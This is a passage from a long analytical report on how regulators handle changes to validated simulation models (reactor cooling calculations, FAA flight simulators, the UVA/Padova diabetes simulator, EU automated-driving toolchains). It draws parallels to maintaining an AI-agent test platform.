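Each effect is also an estimate. Suppose the +30 °F and −25 °F in the invented example could each be wrong by 10 °F. The true net shift could then be anywhere from −15 °F to +25 °F. After ten such corrections, the net figure might be zero but could be wrong by as much as 100 °F in either direction. The absolute sum grows with every correction, so it gives a rough idea of how much the reported temperature depends on estimates made since the last full calculation. An evaluator could keep the same kind of total for an AI test platform.

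Corrections can also interact, so their combined effect may differ from the sum of two separate estimates. For example, a higher pump flow may change how much the new heat-transfer equation matters. Measuring the combined effect requires a run with both changes in place.

Counting this way can require a report even when every change lowers the calculated temperature. Six improvements of 9 °F each add up to 54 °F, so the company has to report within 30 days that its model had been too pessimistic. Reporting this is a nuisance, but the baseline is out of date in this case too.

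A more serious weakness is that the total depends on how people group the changes. If the engineer in the invented example had entered the pump correction and the new equation as one update, the sum would have been 5 °F instead of 55 °F. The +15 °F entry at McGuire also combines two effects of old fuel, which conducts heat poorly but produces less power at its hottest points. There's a good physical reason to treat these effects together, but anyone who adopts an absolute-sum rule needs to define what counts as one change before the first change.

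### Approval before a method changes

Under section 50.46, a company reports the effects of changes and errors. Another section, 10 CFR 50.59, sets out when a company must get the NRC's approval before making a change. Most of its tests concern equipment and procedures, but paragraph (c)(2)(viii) concerns calculations. It requires prior approval for a "departure" from a method of evaluation described in the plant's safety analysis report.

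A company departs from a method if it changes part of the method, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or if it switches to a different method, unless the NRC has already approved that method for the intended use. Where another regulation has more specific criteria for a change, those apply instead.

"Conservative" here means closer to the limit. Suppose the building around a reactor can withstand a pressure of 60 pounds per square inch, and the approved method predicts 50 in an accident. If the company changes one equation and the prediction rises to 52, it can adopt the new equation without approval. If the prediction falls to 45, it needs approval, because the plant now appears safer though the building hasn't changed.

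The direction of a shift therefore matters under section 50.59 but not for the 50 °F count. Section 50.59's prior approval requirement prevents a company from gaining safety margin on paper by choosing a more favorable method. The 50 °F count applies even when nobody has chosen a new method, such as when an engineer finds an old mistake.

### Objections to the 50 °F figure

The 50 °F threshold is the same however close a plant is to the limit. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, a series of small corrections added up to between 60 and 95 °F, depending on the reactor and the type of fuel. The owner filed a 30-day report, PECO Energy's *10 CFR 50.46 Reporting Requirements* (1998), although its highest estimated peak temperature was 1,795 °F, more than 400 °F below the limit. McGuire had the same threshold with only 55 °F to spare. A threshold that shrank as a plant approached the limit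 would match the danger better. But a fixed number is easy to audit, and Peach Bottom's owner had to do little more than send a letter with tables. A large shift in the calculated temperature also shows that the old calculation was wrong, however much margin remains.

The largest entry in Peach Bottom's table shows another difficulty, the model's sensitivity to small changes in its inputs. General Electric, which supplied the model, explained in a 1993 letter attached to the report that such changes could move the results of its SAFER program by about 50 °F up or down. In later runs, the results spanned less than 85 °F in most cases and 102 °F in one. The company traced the variation to how the program advanced through time when several quantities changed quickly at once, and it planned to control the time steps better.

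When a program's results scatter this much, a trivial edit could use up the whole 50 °F allowance, or an accidental shift could offset a real error and hide it. The engineer has to measure the program's own scatter before interpreting a shift, and someone comparing two versions of CARLA with one run each has the same problem. General Electric's plan to reduce the scatter was better than raising the threshold, which would also have let larger errors through.

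The rule also gives no starting date for adding up changes, although it compares a single change with the last acceptable model. PECO Energy counted from the baseline analysis and included errors reported in 1993, 1995 and 1996. Duke's table gives an absolute sum for "this report" only. If a company restarted the count at zero each year, it could make a 20 °F change in each of five years and move the result by 100 °F without sending a 30-day report.

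Many of the estimates also rest on judgment. General Electric used "engineering judgment", not a precise analysis, to estimate the effect of one overlooked drain pipe at less than 10 °F. McGuire's report lists several program corrections with an estimated effect of 0 °F, some on similar grounds. Demanding a full calculation for every small fix would discourage people from making fixes, so accepting these estimates seems a reasonable compromise, as long as someone keeps a list of them and a full calculation eventually replaces them.

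The significance test also covers only temperature, although the rule has other limits. Cladding that stays hot for longer can absorb more oxygen without reaching a higher peak temperature. An error in the length of the accident could therefore bring a plant closer to the 17 percent oxidation limit without counting toward the 50 °F threshold.

The conductivity case shows a more basic gap, which is that the count starts only when somebody changes the model or recognizes an error in it. Evidence from Halden accumulated from the early 1990s, but Duke had changed nothing that would have started the count earlier, and its 30-day report came in 2012. A threshold of 10 °F would not have led to an earlier report, though a duty to compare the model with new experimental data every few years might have.

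### Attempts to revise the rules

The NRC has spent more than a decade trying to replace the limits behind the 50 °F test. Its proposed rule, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), would have extended the reporting requirements to oxidation as well as temperature. A draft of the final version, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements And Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2015), cites research showing that cladding within both the 2,200 °F and 17 percent limits may still become brittle. A plant could therefore track every change in its calculated temperature correctly and still be comparing the result with a limit that may not prevent brittle cladding.

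The new rule never took effect. The commissioners returned it to their staff in April 2024, according to the NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025). In the same notice, the NRC rejected a petition from Ralph Meyer to abolish the temperature and oxidation limits, because it preferred an approach based on estimates of risk. Meyer had argued that calculations of both are highly uncertain where a fuel rod bursts, and proposed limiting the share of rods that burst to 1 percent in a small break and 10 percent in a large one. Westinghouse and three other industry bodies opposed the petition.

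In July 2026 the agency proposed a much wider revision under a presidential order to overhaul its regulations. The summary in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* mentions no change to the 50 °F figure but includes a change to section 50.59. A company with an acceptable program of verification, validation and uncertainty estimates could adopt new methods without the advance NRC approval they now need. Much would then depend on how strictly the NRC examined those programs.

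For changes to the plant itself, companies could use numerical estimates of risk. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter on the proposal from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the thresholds. A change must raise the yearly probability of core damage by less than 5 in 10 million, and the total probability must stay below 1 in 10,000. Because the second threshold caps the total, a change that lowers the risk makes room for one that raises it, which the 50 °F rule doesn't allow.

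The committee generally supports the proposal but warns that removing detailed requirements could introduce new weaknesses, and that revising so much so quickly could leave contradictions. The proposal was still not final in October 2026, when a different rule became the first major reactor regulation completed under the order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

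## Flight simulators: reference tests repeated on a schedule and after changes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires flight simulator operators to rerun a stored set of tests every year, even if nobody has changed the simulator or suspects a fault. The reactor rule's 50 °F count, by contrast, starts only when somebody changes the model or finds a mistake in it.

A full flight simulator reproduces a cockpit, with working controls and instruments, a projected view and a motion system. Airlines use it to train and examine pilots. Since 1980 they have been able to do some or all of this work in simulators, according to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006). The pilot is the system under test, and the simulator is the test platform. The FAA's simulator rules don't cover the approval of an airplane's own software. If the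 simulated controls are lighter than the real ones, an examiner may pass a pilot who has learned to use too little force.

### The master test guide

The 2006 rule created Part 60 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use*, the text in force on July 10, 2026, grades full flight simulators from Level A up to Level D and makes one company, the *sponsor*, responsible for each simulator. Its sections on testing and modifications have been in their present form since December 2022. Section 60.33 is now an empty placeholder, though Part 60's opening section still refers to it. The unofficial copy at CustomsMobile lists it as a section on fraud and falsified records.

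To qualify a simulator, the sponsor prepares a *qualification test guide*. For each test, the guide gives the starting conditions, the steps, the data recorded from the real airplane, a tolerance and the simulator's result. The airplane data normally come from the manufacturer's test flights. FAA staff witness some of the tests, and an FAA pilot flies the simulator to judge it as a whole. If the simulator passes, the completed guide becomes the *master qualification test guide*, and the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification that lists the tasks the simulator may be used for.

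The guide also contains a configuration record, which lists the revision numbers of the aerodynamic, engine and flight-control data and identifies the computer, visual system and motion system. The sponsor keeps one copy beside the simulator and gives another to the FAA. If the master guide goes missing and the sponsor doesn't replace it within 30 days, the simulator automatically loses its qualification.

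### One test and its tolerances

Pilots notice how the controls feel, so one test measures how the control column moves. An engineer moves the column away from neutral, lets go and records its motion. The column swings back past neutral and comes to rest after a few smaller swings. The engineer then compares the recording with one from the real airplane. In this example, the column starts 100 mm from neutral. The airplane's figures are invented, but the tolerances come from Part 60's appendix on airplane simulators.

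| Measurement | Airplane | Tolerance | Accepted in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the column first crosses neutral | 0.30 s | ±10% | 0.27 to 0.33 s |
| First full cycle after that | 1.00 s | ±20% | 0.80 to 1.20 s |
| First overshoot | 40 mm | ±10% of first overshoot | 36 to 44 mm |
| Second overshoot | 16 mm | ±10% of first overshoot | 12 to 20 mm |
| Number of overshoots above 5 mm | 3 | ±1 | 2 to 4 |

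Overshoots smaller than 5 percent of the starting displacement don't count. The tolerance on timing widens by ten percentage points with each cycle, presumably because the later swings are small and a pilot would hardly feel them.

The FAA offers this method as guidance and accepts others. If the airplane has hydraulically powered controls, the engineer may instead push the control through its full range at set speeds and measure the force. A fast sweep takes more force than a slow one, and the simulator's extra force must match the airplane's to within 2 pounds or 10 percent, whichever is larger.

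The sponsor knows all the tests in advance and could tune the simulator to pass them. Part 60 forbids programming a model to be correct only at the test points. The recorded tests can't detect this tuning, which may be unintentional, but a pilot who flies freely between those points might notice it.

### Slow drift and small differences

Suppose the simulator's control column first crossed neutral after 0.29 seconds in the first year's test, and after 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 seconds in the next three years. All four results are within tolerance, so comparing them with the airplane's would reveal no problem. Comparing them with the first year's result shows a steady drift, perhaps from a worn part. The FAA encourages sponsors to make this second comparison. It suggests no tolerance for it, but says sponsors should investigate any difference that normal variation between runs can't explain. The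 baseline has to stay fixed, because comparing each year only with the one before would show only steps of 0.01 seconds.

eCFR includes a sample comparison for cockpit sound, with the loudness of 26 frequency bands at the first evaluation and at a later one. The differences average 1.1 decibels if the engineer ignores their signs. With the signs, the average would be a drop of only 0.4 decibels, because some bands grew louder while others grew quieter.

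Sometimes the reference data come from the manufacturer's engineering simulator instead of a flight. The tolerance then generally shrinks to 40 percent of its usual size, so ±10 percent becomes ±4 percent, because both machines run the same models and should nearly agree. The appendix attributes the remaining differences to causes such as processor architecture, update rates and the order in which the programs run. An evaluator who moves an AI test to new servers could likewise require much closer agreement between two installations of one simulator than between the simulator and reality.

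### When the sponsor has to test again

| Occasion | What the sponsor must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Check that the simulator works | Within the 24 hours before use |
| Quarterly inspection | Run part of the test set | Four evenly spaced inspections that cover all tests each year |
| FAA evaluation | Give the agency access to the simulator and its results | Every 12 months, or up to 36 with a good quality system |
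| Modification | Notify two offices and run the affected tests | Before use |
| New data about the airplane | Tell the FAA, then send a schedule for adopting the data or a reason not to | 10 days, then 45 days |
| Change at a real airport | Update the simulated airport | 45 days for approach lights, 90 for runways and taxiways, 180 for buildings |
| FAA directive | Modify the simulator as ordered | Set in the directive |

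An FAA evaluation normally takes four hours. The team spends about a third of the time repeating 8 to 15 tests from the master guide and the rest flying the simulator. The FAA can also visit without notice.

Section 60.23 in the eCFR, *Modifications to FSTDs* (flight simulation training devices), defines what counts as a modification. A change to hardware or software counts if it is meant to alter how the simulated airplane moves, or if it affects performance or handling, including the motion, visual, control-force and sound systems. Adding or removing simulated equipment counts if this changes the Statement of Qualification or the master guide. A change to the guide also counts if it affects required test results or the approved airplane data.

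The sponsor must notify the FAA's Flight Standards office and the authority that approves the training program. It may use the modified simulator as soon as both approve, or after 21 days if neither has replied or if one has approved and the other hasn't replied. If the FAA requires an evaluation, the simulator must pass it before use.

The notice must describe the change and the results the sponsor expects from it. This prediction helps an engineer tell intended effects from side effects. For example, if a new engine model is expected only to lengthen the takeoff run, but the simulator also becomes harder to steer, something else has changed. The FAA's *FSTD Sponsor Notification Form* allows one change per form, so a sponsor can't combine several changes and report only their net effect.

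The sponsor decides whether a change needs a notice. According to the FAA's *Notification of FSTD Modification and Validation Data Updates* (2011), not every change is a modification, and routine software updates are exempt. An update that looks routine may still affect the simulator's handling, as the MuJoCo upgrade affected Gym's robots. The scheduled tests should reveal the effect within a year if one of them measures it.

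The duty to report new airplane data covers cases like the aging reactor fuel, where the evidence changes but the model doesn't. But it depends on the sponsor learning of the data. The FAA encourages sponsors to stay in touch with the manufacturer and doesn't require them to search for new data.

When the real airplane gets new flight software, the old data remain valid for any test the update doesn't affect. If the effect is small and the update adds no new functions, the manufacturer adds results from its engineering simulator. A large effect or a new function generally requires new flight-test data. An engine thrust rating requires data from flights with that rating if it is at least 5 percent above a flight-tested rating or at least 15 percent below the lowest flight-tested one. The FAA waives this requirement for an increase if flights have already confirmed that the increase doesn't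 change how the airplane flies.

The FAA approves each simulator for a particular training program and airplane variation, under eCFR's *Training program*. A sponsor who wants to teach a maneuver outside a simulator's current qualification must have the simulator evaluated for that maneuver, even if no software has changed.

### Failed tests and idle simulators

If a result falls outside its tolerance during an evaluation, the team may repeat the test or have the guide amended. The FAA can also grant a lower level, such as Level C for a simulator that fails only the Level D sound test. Repeating a test makes sense if somebody set it up wrongly. But a simulator that fails half of its runs at random has an 88 percent chance of passing at least one of three runs, so a team that accepted any pass would approve many faulty simulators.

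Nobody may use a simulator for a maneuver that depends on a broken part, and the sponsor normally has 30 days to repair the part. If the FAA concludes that the simulator as a whole no longer meets its standards, it gives the sponsor at least seven days to respond. Any loss of qualification takes effect at least 30 days after the FAA's final notice, or immediately in an emergency.

eCFR lists events that end a qualification without any decision by the FAA. A simulator loses it if the sponsor misses the required inspections or moves the machine to another location, "regardless of distance". It also loses it if a year passes in which nobody uses it for approved training and no pilot who has recently flown the airplane confirms in writing that the two still match. The FAA then decides how much of the initial evaluation to repeat. After a year out of service, the sponsor has to run the entire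 test guide again. After two years, the simulator must meet current standards instead of those under which it first qualified.

### Stalls beyond the recorded data

Repeated tests can't find errors in conditions that the guide doesn't cover. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. According to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016), the older tests mostly checked the speed at which a stall happened and covered little of the airplane's behavior beyond the stall warning. A simulator could pass them every year and still behave unlike the airplane in a full stall.

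The FAA reviewed several accidents and found that poor simulators may have contributed. In the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, the angle of attack reached about 27 degrees, 13 degrees beyond the stall. Under the 2016 standards, a simulator used for full-stall training must model angles up to at least 10 degrees beyond the stall. The simulator manufacturer CAE objected that a pilot who recovers correctly reduces the angle at once. The FAA kept the requirement and noted that the Colgan airplane reached its peak angle only after the pilot had responded wrongly for 30 seconds.

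Industry guidance had recommended the same 10 degrees since 1986. Simulators qualified before May 31, 2016 would normally have kept their old standards, so the FAA issued a directive. Since March 12, 2019, sponsors have had to meet that directive before using an older simulator to teach full stalls, flight in icing or gusty crosswinds, or recovery from extreme attitudes or bounced landings. The FAA estimated that modifying existing simulators for the new training would cost $72.7 million.

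Even then, reference data may be missing for some older simulators because nobody recorded how the airplane stalls in a turn or at cruise. In those cases, the FAA dropped the tests against measured data and relies on an experienced pilot's judgment of the model. It also requires simulators for upset training to alert the instructor when a maneuver goes beyond the validated range. The display shows how much confidence to place in the model, based on whether its data came from flights or predictions.

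### Testing an AI platform without the agent

An evaluator could test the simulated office in the same way as the control column, with a script in place of the agent. On every run, the script opens a shared file, asks for the payroll folder without permission and sends a message with an oversized attachment. If the evaluator has recorded how the real office responds to those actions, the recordings serve as the airplane data in a small master guide. Some responses must match exactly, such as a refusal to open the folder, while others need a tolerance, such as the time a search takes. Leaving out the agent rules it out as the source of any difference, and the test takes little enough computing to run every week and after each update.

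The 100 transcripts that people have already graded can serve as the judge's reference set. Having the judge regrade them on a schedule could reveal an unannounced change to its model. The simulated colleagues are harder to test because their replies vary. The evaluator would have to send each message several times and compare how often the colleague gives way, asks a question or refuses from one test to the next.

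Recordings of an airplane type's flights remain useful for decades because the type changes slowly, but an office may replace its chat program next month. The evaluator therefore needs deadlines like those for airports, such as 90 days to record the new program's responses and update the simulator.

Like the instructor's display, the harness could also flag every action for which the guide has no recorded response. If the agent takes such an action in 200 of the 1,200 runs, the evaluator can report those runs separately and record the missing responses in the real office.

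## The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator: new versions of an accepted model

The universities of Virginia (UVA) and Padova developed a computer simulation of people with type 1 diabetes. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers. The controllers under test are software that decides how much insulin to give, so this case is closer to testing an AI agent than flight simulators are. The universities have since released two major revisions of the simulator.

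People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets muscle and fat take up glucose from the blood. An *artificial pancreas* consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump, and a controller that adjusts the pump based on the sensor's readings. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels. Too much causes *hypoglycemia*, a glucose level below 70 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), which is more urgent because the brain stores only a few minutes' supply of fuel.

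### A body in equations

The simulator follows the glucose from a meal through the stomach and gut into the blood, where the liver adds more. The brain and red blood cells use a constant amount, muscle and fat use an amount that depends on insulin, and the kidneys remove some if the level gets high. Insulin from the pump passes slowly from under the skin into the blood and acts after a delay. A sensor model then adds the time lag and errors of a real device, and the controller uses that reading to set the next dose.

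*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version. It has 26 adjustable parameters, such as how strongly insulin acts on the liver, and each virtual patient is one set of values for them. The 300 patients are split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Most earlier diabetes simulators predicted population averages, which could hide a controller's danger to someone unusually sensitive to insulin.

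The values came from chemical-tracer measurements of glucose in 204 adults without diabetes, because no comparable measurements of patients existed. The team kept the variation between those adults and shifted some averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose production. It then adjusted the values again to create virtual children and adolescents, making children more sensitive to insulin than adults and adolescents less sensitive.

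Kovatchev and colleagues also simulated a failure that nobody could test on people, in which a pump jams and empties its 300 units of insulin at its maximum rate. In a very insulin-sensitive patient, glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes. In an insensitive patient, the same drop took more than two hours.

### What the FDA accepted in 2008

The developers deposited the simulator with the FDA in a master file, a confidential file that applicants can cite in their own submissions. In April 2008 the FDA allowed a human trial of a controller with simulation as the only preclinical evidence of its safety and effectiveness.

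Kovatchev and colleagues describe this as acceptance for certain types of preclinical experiments and say it would be premature to claim FDA approval. They also warn that a controller that does well in simulation may not do well in people. Simulation can rule out bad controllers and test extreme cases before a clinical trial, but it can't replace the trial.

The published evidence for the first version was thin. The 2009 paper says the virtual patients reproduced the spread of insulin doses that real patients need, glucose traces from children in a clinical trial, and moderate hypoglycemia that researchers had induced in adults, but it gives no sample sizes or scores for these checks. It gives more detail on the sensor model, whose errors did not differ significantly from those of 56 sensors worn by 28 patients. Visentin's doctoral thesis from Padova, *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas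 and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (2016), states that nobody had validated the simulator against clinical trial data when the project began. This seems to conflict with the checks listed in the 2009 paper, unless Visentin meant a formal comparison with numbers.

### The 2013 version and low blood glucose

In later trials of artificial pancreases in people, hypoglycemia was much more frequent than simulations had indicated, according to Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*.

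Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, explain the repair. Below a certain glucose level, insulin paradoxically acts more strongly. The old equation for the glucose that muscle and fat take up left this out, and the new one adds a factor:

2008: uptake = (a + b·X) · G / (c + G)

2013: uptake = (a + b·X·(1 + r·risk)) · G / (c + G)

G is the glucose in the tissues, X is the current effect of insulin, and a, b, c and r are constants. The risk term is zero at or above the patient's usual glucose level, grows as blood glucose falls below it, and stops growing at 60 mg/dL. The team also added glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose, partly so that developers could test pumps that deliver both insulin and glucagon.

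To check the new factor, the researchers used data from 32 patients whose glucose had been lowered to 50 mg/dL under high insulin. They fitted a simpler model with the same factor to the readings before glucose reached 60 mg/dL, and used it to predict the rest. Its predictions were too low, as expected, because the simpler model had no glucagon to push glucose back up. However, errors of many sizes in that direction would have passed this check. For injected glucagon, they had 13 data sets from 11 adults, and they acknowledge that constantly changing insulin made the glucagon's effect hard to isolate.

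The team also replaced the virtual patients. The average adult's weight fell from 79.7 to 69.7 kg and fasting glucose from 143 to 120 mg/dL. One unit of insulin now covered an average of 15.9 grams of carbohydrate instead of 10.5, partly because the team had changed the rule for calculating this ratio. At these averages, a meal with 50 grams of carbohydrate calls for about 3.1 units of insulin in the new version and 4.8 in the old.

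Visentin compared both versions with 96 glucose traces from 24 adults, who had each eaten dinner and breakfast during two 22-hour hospital stays. For each trace, all 100 virtual adults received the same meal and insulin as the real patient, and Visentin kept the one whose glucose best matched the patient's.

| Measure | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of hypoglycemia | 37 | 19 | 32 |
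| Average share of time in hypoglycemia | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Clinically wrong points during hypoglycemia | – | 59.3% | 13.5% |
| Clinically wrong points in the normal range | – | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Clinically wrong points at high glucose | – | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The old version of the simulator was almost as good as the new one except at low glucose, where insulin controllers are most dangerous. An average over all readings would have hidden most of this fault.

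The new version overstates time in hypoglycemia by about half, whereas the old one understated it by more than a third. Both differences are statistically significant. The new version produces slightly fewer episodes than the real patients had, but they last longer. Overstating hypoglycemia is the more cautious error in a safety test, but a developer who tunes a controller to avoid exaggerated lows may end up giving too little insulin.

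Choosing the best of 100 candidates also makes both versions look better than they are. A close match shows that the population contains someone who responds like the real patient to that meal, but no single virtual adult could match the same person's responses to both dinner and breakfast. The first two rows matter because a close match doesn't show that the virtual patients as a group face the same risks as real ones.

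The developers submitted the 2013 version to the FDA in April of that year. Dalla Man and colleagues report that the FDA also accepted this version, and that both acceptances cover only a single meal. There appears to be no public FDA document explaining how much the agency rechecked or what result would have led it to refuse.

### From one meal to one day

The single-meal limit became a problem as researchers began testing controllers over weeks. In the 2008 and 2013 versions, nothing in the virtual patient changes during the day, so three identical meals produce three identical glucose curves, and a controller that adapts to daily patterns has none to learn.

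Visentin fitted the model to data from 47 patients who had eaten three meals during each of three 23-hour stays. The model described their glucose well only if digestion speed and insulin sensitivity could differ between meals. The fitted values resembled those of the simulator's own patients, but this is only limited support for the simulator because the fitting method started from the simulator's values and pulled the estimates toward them.

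To add daily variation, the developers used data from 20 patients who had eaten the same meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Insulin was least effective at breakfast on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in such a small group. The developers sorted the patients into seven daily patterns and assigned one to each virtual patient. They then simulated the same experiment and found the results satisfactory, with higher glucose after breakfast than after the other meals. Because the patterns came from those same 20 patients, this result shows that the developers built them in correctly, but it is little evidence that the patterns hold for other people.

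*The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) presents the resulting version, often called S2017. S2017 also includes the rise in glucose that many patients have before waking, newer fast-acting insulins, inhaled insulin, and new error models for sensors and finger-prick meters. The developers say it extends the simulator's valid use from one meal to one day. In the abstract, they describe the 2013 version as FDA-accepted but do not say this of S2017, and there seems to be no public FDA decision on it.

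Later work has mostly added parts to this version. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec 100 U/mL in Type 1 Diabetes*, for example, adds a model of a long-acting insulin.

### Old results under a new version

Suppose a controller passed its tests on the 2008 version with almost no hypoglycemia, and the developer then learns that this version produced about half as many episodes as real patients had. Doubling the controller's count would not correct the result, so the developer has to run the controller again. Visentin's virtual patients received insulin doses copied from the hospital records, whereas a controller adjusts doses as glucose changes. A controller that cuts insulin early may never enter the range where the versions differ, and one that reacts late may do far worse than the old test suggested.

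The two runs are hard to compare because both the equations and the patients changed. To separate the two effects, a careful developer would add an intermediate run with the new equations and the old patients, much as Duke's engineers separated a new fuel program from the correction for aging fuel. The old patients have no values for the new constants, so the developer would have to choose those values and record the choice.

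No public FDA rule appears to require such a retest, and there seems to be no public record of the agency asking for one. The lack of a retest matters less for a controller that has since gone through clinical trials, because results from people outweigh the earlier simulation. It matters more for controllers that haven't been tested in people, and for extreme cases that never will be, such as the jammed pump. In the 2013 equations, insulin acts more strongly as glucose falls, which should shorten the 37.5 minutes, while glucagon should lengthen them, and only a rerun can show which effect is larger.

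Evaluators also need to decide how closely simulated results must match real ones. In *Type 1 diabetes patient decision simulator for in silico testing*, Vettoretti, Facchinetti and colleagues (2018) report that their simulated data match real patients well. The median time in hypoglycemia was 2.14 percent in simulated patients, a third less than the 3.17 percent in real ones, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The lack of significance doesn't make the two equivalent, because a study can easily miss a difference of this size. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* instead tests whether the difference lies inside an equivalence margin. The study built simulators from the recorded data of trial participants, switched each virtual participant to the other type of controller in the trial, and compared the simulated outcome with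 the real one.

Papers tend to attach the FDA's acceptance to the simulator's name instead of a version. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes version 3.2 of the commercial edition as FDA-approved in 2008. That edition uses the 2013 equations, so the 2008 decision can't have covered it. It also has 10 virtual patients per age group instead of 100. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* cites FDA approval of the original to support tests on Simglucose, an independent open-source rewrite of the 2008 version. Outsiders can't easily check such rewrites against the commercial edition because even users of that edition don't know how it is implemented, as Erlbeck notes in a thesis on another rewrite.

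Some users of the simulator state its limits. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* lists the lack of daily variation in version 3.2 as an assumption and acknowledges that this may weaken simulations of several meals.

### Credibility for a stated use

The FDA accepted the first two versions before it had a general framework for judging such models. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a verification and validation standard for medical devices. The FDA built on it in its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*.

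Both start with the *question of interest*, which is the decision to be made. For an insulin controller, this might be whether it is safe enough to try on adults in a hospital. The *context of use* then states what the model will contribute, such as predictions of hypoglycemia after one meal, used in place of animal tests. *Model risk* combines the model's influence on the decision, relative to other evidence, with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. In April 2008 the simulator's influence was very high because the FDA had no animal results to consider alongside it. Close supervision in a hospital limits the harm but doesn't remove it.

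Higher model risk requires stronger evidence. V&V 40 lists 13 factors, including the quality of the software, numerical errors, the choice of test subjects and how closely the validation resembles the intended use. The company sets a goal for each factor and explains why that goal is sufficient. The FDA's guidance also separates validation evidence from calibration evidence, which shows that the model agrees with the data used to set its values. The simulated breakfasts that matched the 20 patients would count as calibration evidence.

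The framework sets no numerical trigger for model changes like the reactor rule's 50 °F, and no yearly retest like the FAA's. Any duty to recheck is implied by its reasoning. If a developer changes the equations, earlier comparisons with patients were made with a different model, and a company that still relies on them has to explain why they apply. If the context of use grows from one meal to one day, the company has to assess credibility again even if the software hasn't changed. This leaves room for judgment about small changes, but two companies could judge the same update differently without either breaking a rule.

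The same reasoning applies to the simulated office. An error in the 3 percent unsafe rate does little damage while the company uses it to decide whether to start a pilot in which a person approves every action. If a manager later cites the rate as the reason to drop those approvals, the model risk rises sharply even though neither the agent nor the platform has changed. The FDA's guidance itself wouldn't cover the office, since it applies to models based on physics or biological mechanisms and excludes stand-alone AI models.

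### Changes approved in advance

A separate FDA procedure covers changes to the device. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new FDA review before making a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits AI poorly because developers may want to retrain a model every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA authorize a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

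A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect, which the reactor rule handles by adding up absolute values.

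In a hypothetical example, a controller uses a neural network to predict glucose, and its manufacturer wants to retrain the network every quarter. The plan allows new weights (the numbers the network learns) but no new inputs. A retrained network must predict at least as well as the authorized one on stored data from 500 patients. In the 2013 version of the simulator, it must not increase the average time in hypoglycemia by more than 0.2 percentage points. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release an update only if it passes both tests.

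The baseline has to stay fixed, as in the yearly flight simulator tests, so the 0.2 points are measured from the originally authorized controller. Similarly, when a new device seeks clearance by comparison with an older one, the law allows comparison only with the version that the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan.

Such a plan also ties the manufacturer to one version of the simulator. Replacing the 2013 simulator with the 2017 one would change the test that the FDA reviewed, and a change to an authorized plan generally needs a new submission. To prepare for this, the manufacturer could describe the switch in the original plan, including a bridging study of the authorized controller and a new limit calculated from the results.

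## Automated driving approval: stored toolchain versions and traceable results

A company that wants EU approval for a driverless vehicle must store every version of its simulation tools that produced data for the approval, and must be able to trace the data to the version it came from. By contrast, researchers often cite the FDA's acceptance of the diabetes simulator without naming a version.

This duty comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route or in a parking facility. Before selling such a vehicle, the manufacturer needs *type-approval*, a decision by a national authority that the design meets the rules. Simulation can supply only part of the evidence. The authority must also run or witness physical tests, such as checking whether the vehicle keeps to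 its lane and stops for a pedestrian.

Part 4 of the regulation's Annex III sets out how a manufacturer shows that its toolchain is credible, meaning good enough for how the manufacturer uses it. The assessment ends by defining which uses of the toolchain may support the approval.

### The clauses on versions

Manufacturers often release new versions of a toolchain, and clause 3.2.2 requires them to keep a release history. They must describe what changed between releases, name the software version and hardware arrangement, and record the internal review that accepted each release. The hardware arrangement matters because the same scenario can run entirely on a desktop computer or with the vehicle's real control unit connected to the simulation.

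If a manufacturer makes 40 toolchain releases during development and uses three of them to produce approval data, clause 3.2.3.1 requires it to store those three. The manufacturer also has to document how it validated the models and which results it accepted as good enough. Another clause requires it to trace each output to the simulation setup, so an auditor who doubts a figure in the approval file can find the release and settings behind it.

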